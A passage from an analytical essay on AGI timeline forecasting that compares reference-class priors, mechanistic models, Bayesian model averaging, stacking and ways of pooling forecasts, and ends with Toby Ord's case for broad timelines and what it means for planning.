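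They also distinguished data about similar cases from a Bayesian prior, which is what someone believes before seeing new evidence. The research on planning therefore gives little support to Laplace's rule, which uses no data about other projects. It gives more support to Davidson's reference classes, though he considered them weak.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) that people had lost sight of such distinctions. He listed things that people had called the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, trusting an intuition that something is unlikely and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. Cotra's model appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

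Kokotajlo's main complaint was that the other methods had gained undeserved credibility from their association with reference classes. He quoted someone who said that forecasters must use the outside view for an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He called this backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases. He wanted people to name the method they were using, not to abandon any of those on his lists. Some readers replied that most people still neglect precedents and need encouragement to consider them. That may be true, but a forecaster can encourage people to use reference classes without calling them "the outside view".

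Humbali makes a similar mistake in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* when he calls Moravec's date a base rate. Yudkowsky answers that a base rate has to come from cases that are similar enough, and that evolution producing a brain is too unlike engineers producing an AI. On this view, a figure taken from biology does not become an outside view just because it is simple.

### Overconfidence, tuning and unknown obstacles

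Checking whether a model's links have been measured and whether its interim predictions came true gives some protection against overconfidence, because it reveals the model's guesses and past errors. But detail can still make readers trust a model more. Yudkowsky suspected that the many alternative calculations in Cotra's report would have this effect, even though they were meant to show how uncertain it was.

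Tuning is a problem because a forecaster can move the date by decades by changing one poorly known input. Yudkowsky sarcastically identified the rate of algorithmic progress as the adjustable number that had let Open Philanthropy's model arrive at thirty years. If AGI needs twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and spending and the price of compute change at Cotra's rates, the wait is 44 years with no algorithmic progress, about 30 years with her rate of algorithmic progress, and 16 years with the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI later estimated.

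Good measurements narrow this range, and recording predictions in advance makes it harder to change the input afterwards. Forecasters can also tune a prior, for instance by choosing its start date. Both kinds of forecast therefore need checking for tuning, and the prior has no clear advantage in this respect.

None of the six tests deals properly with unknown obstacles. A model can have good measurements and a record of successful predictions, then fail because of something that had never mattered before. The changed-conditions test may make this problem worse by encouraging forecasters to dismiss earlier failures. Unknown obstacles are the best reason to keep some weight on a reference-class prior, because the time past projects took includes delays nobody foresaw.

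An ignorance prior needn't imply a distant date. The eleven successful technologies on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years, and 75 years after 1956 is 2031. AGI in the early 2030s would have taken about as long as a typical success on the list. This is only weak support for that date, since the list leaves out the fields that failed.

Another rough check is to compare overruns instead of durations, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades of 65–75% for *AI 2027* amount to events taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted, which would stretch a forecast of twelve months to 16 to 18. Even if the remaining time doubled, a forecast of late 2027 made in late 2026 would move back by only a year, whereas Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2052 would move to 2084. A missing idea that took decades to find would cause a much longer delay, and we can't estimate how likely that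 is from a list of projects that succeeded.

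## Weighing several models instead of choosing one

The chance of an unknown obstacle is a reason to keep some weight on a prior even when a mechanistic model has good support. Model averaging makes that compromise explicit, because the forecaster weights each model by the probability that it is the right one and takes the weighted average of the models' forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% weight to an ignorance prior and 70% to a mechanistic model. The prior implies a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, as Laplace's rule will at the end of 2026, and the model implies an 80% chance. The combined forecast is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 80%, or about 60%.

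### Shifting the weights

New results change the models' weights according to Bayes' rule. If the mechanistic model gave an interim result a probability of 0.5, the ignorance prior gave it 0.1, and the result occurred, the ratio of the mechanistic model's weight to the ignorance prior's would increase fivefold.

| | Ignorance prior | Mechanistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability given to the result | 0.1 | 0.5 |
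| Product | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| New weight | 8% | 92% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from about 60% to about 75%, although neither model's forecast has changed. Strictly, those forecasts should change too. For example, if the result came sooner than the mechanistic model predicted, that model's AGI date should move earlier.

### Missing predictions

The weak point in this example is the 0.1. Laplace's rule gives probabilities only to "AGI" and "no AGI", so it doesn't predict test scores or time horizons. Somebody has to decide what it would have predicted before such results can reduce its weight, and that decision can affect the weight more than the result does.

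| Probability the ignorance prior supposedly gave the result | New weight of the mechanistic model | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 50% |

If a forecaster weights the models using only the record of failure to build AGI, as Davidson did with the versions of his prior, the model with the earlier date can only lose weight until AGI arrives. Suppose the mechanistic model gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2031. If AGI has not arrived by then, the model's weight falls from 70% to 56%. The forecaster would therefore give the mechanistic model the least weight just before AGI arrived.

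We can fill the gap by assuming that the result had a probability of 0.5 if AGI will arrive by 2036 and 0.05 otherwise. Someone using the ignorance prior should then have given the result a probability of 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.05, or about 0.1. But under the same assumption, seeing the result raises their forecast for AGI by 2036 from 12% to 58%. That forecast no longer comes from ignorance alone, because choosing the two probabilities took knowledge of AI.

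METR's November finding about Anthropic raises a different problem, since it surprised the mechanistic forecasters as well. Suppose our mechanistic model had given such a fast pace a 4% chance, more than any version of the AI Futures Project's model did. If we decide that the ignorance prior would have given it 1%, the mechanistic model's weight rises from 70% to 90%. If we decide on 10%, because a vaguer forecast should leave more room for surprises, its weight falls to 48%. Unexpectedly fast progress would then have lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 60% to 45%.

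This absurd result comes from holding the mechanistic forecast at 80% while changing its weight. Lifland and colleagues avoided it by filtering their model's simulations instead, but that procedure can't show whether to trust the model less.

### When none of the models is right

These calculations assume that one of the models is true. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) explains that if none is, accumulating data still give nearly all the weight to the model closest to the truth, even if it is not very close. Three independent results like the one in the first example would raise the mechanism's weight to 99.7%, but this would show only that it predicts better than the ignorance prior, not that its date for AGI is right.

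The weights also depend on details that hardly affect the predictions. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a model has an unknown quantity that probably lies between −1 and 1, and the prior for that quantity is a bell curve with a spread of 10. Widening the spread to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, because the prior is already nearly flat over that range, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. A forecaster who makes a prior vaguer out of caution may therefore remove most of the model's influence.

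Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions. The statistician leaves out one observation at a time, has each model predict it from the rest, and finds the mixture that would have given the omitted observations the highest probability. Stacking can keep two flawed models if each makes up for the other's errors. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) uses stacking for statistical models written by a language model, because there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

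The same is true of AI timelines, but stacking needs many observations of the thing being predicted, and the first arrival of AGI is a single event. Forecasters could instead stack models of time horizons or revenue, but the best weights for predicting next year's revenue might be poor for predicting AGI. An ignorance prior also couldn't be scored on revenue, because it makes no prediction about it.

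### Models that share inputs

Models that rely on the same data should not count as separate evidence. Suppose three mechanistic models each give an 80% chance of AGI by 2036 and one ignorance prior gives 12%. With equal weights, the average is 63%. If the three are variants of one model and together get the same weight as the prior, the average is 46%. This is partition dependence again, although here we can inspect the models to see what they share.

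Lifland and colleagues use three methods to forecast an automated coder, but all three feed the same model, so a mistake in the rest of it would move all three dates together. Shared inputs have already led forecasters to make the same error, as when Cotra and Davidson both underestimated the growth of effective compute.

Overlap matters for people's forecasts too. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that forecasters often disagree more because they have different information than because of random error. They model that information as partly overlapping. Suppose two people start at 50% and each moves to 70%. If both read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. If each found independent evidence, it should be 84%, which no average can produce because an average always lies within the range of the forecasts that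 go into it.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

The usual alternative to averaging probabilities is to take the geometric mean of the odds. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or a probability of 3.2%, whereas the average of the probabilities is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* calls 3.2% a bad answer for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust.

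In the example with 12% and 80%, the averaging method hardly matters, since the geometric mean of the odds with the same weights gives 59% instead of 60%. It matters much more when one forecast is close to zero. If the ignorance prior gave 0.1% instead of 12%, averaging the probabilities would give 56%, but averaging the odds would give 25%. If one model gave AGI by 2036 no chance at all, averaging the odds would make the combined forecast zero, however small that model's weight.

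Averaging probabilities is correct when the forecaster thinks one of the models is right and the weights are the chances of each. The case for averaging odds is stronger when the forecasts are the considered judgements of informed people. Averaging odds has done better in tests on geopolitical questions, and it treats new evidence consistently, so a discovery that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the averaged odds.

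For Epoch AI's 2023 review of timelines, its staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, with average weights of 50% for biological anchors and 28% for Davidson's semi-informative prior. Averaging the probabilities produced a median of 2089, which was not the median of any single model. For five forecasts based on judgement, they averaged the odds and got 2045. Epoch AI warned that the result for the models was sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the method of averaging.

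The weights varied a lot between colleagues. One gave Davidson's prior 50% and biological anchors 42%, while another gave them 8% and 83%. The first set of weights gives a 26% chance of advanced AI by 2050 when applied to the models' published figures, and the second gives 41%.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should adopt "broad timelines", meaning a distribution that covers a wide range of dates, instead of trying to decide whether short or long timelines are right. He thought it would be reasonable to mix the forecasts of three experts who disagree, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

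Ord's first reason is that equally informed people disagree. A narrow forecast gives the other side very little chance of seeing things more clearly, but in a dispute between equals they should do so about half the time. He also thinks there is too little evidence to settle the matter. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he doubts that progress on one test reveals how many more abilities AI still lacks. Mathematics and coding improved quickly because a computer can check the answers, but an AI learning the same way to run a profitable café would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

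Ord's second reason is that forecasters known for short timelines often spread their probability over many years. He examined Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord imagined a policymaker concluding that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive. He thought this was a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

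Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to a hundred years away. His median was the same in July. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress.

Ord's argument supports a wide distribution better than it supports any particular median. Kokotajlo's forecast was also wide, but its median was eight years earlier than Ord's. Disagreement among forecasters justifies weighting their views equally only while there is no good way to tell who is better informed. Once some forecasters have predicted interim results better than others, their views should count for more.

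### Planning with a wide distribution

Ord warns that the uncertainty doesn't justify picking whichever plausible date one likes best, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until the events are under way.

Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, when they are least ready. But he also defends projects that take years, such as founding a research field or negotiating a treaty. A book needs about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. The argument is weaker if AI is likely to arrive sooner. If the chance within five years is 50%, a five-year project must have twice the effect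 of an immediate one to be equally worthwhile, and at 80%, five times the effect. Ord thinks some projects are worthwhile even then, because their effects could be ten or a hundred times larger.

One researcher accepts the wide distribution but argues that most people should still work on short timelines, because fewer people are preparing for them, the danger is greater, and it is easier to make concrete plans for a world that resembles the present one. Much of the work would also still be useful if AI came later. The researcher put the chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years at about 25%.

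Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note published before Ord's argument, gives reasons on the other side. More time lets people build money, skills and understanding. The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a later date lowers the risk of a few people seizing power. At the upper figure, someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do more good in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. If they thought the 2027 scenario was twice as likely as the 2035 one, more than 0.75 points would be enough.

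Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover probably does the most good if AI is two to ten years away, with researchers best placed to help at the early end of that range and funders at the late end. Work on making the future better in other ways does the most good if AI is more than ten years away. Ord similarly wants people to specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date.

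Forecasts have moved sharply since March. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier twice, first two weeks after Ord made his case and again in November. Ord had read Kokotajlo's curve as giving a 27% chance of one milestone by 2028. Lifland and colleagues now give essentially the same milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028.

Even that forecast leaves at least a one in three chance of a later date. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes, with no fallback, that everything will be decided in 2027.
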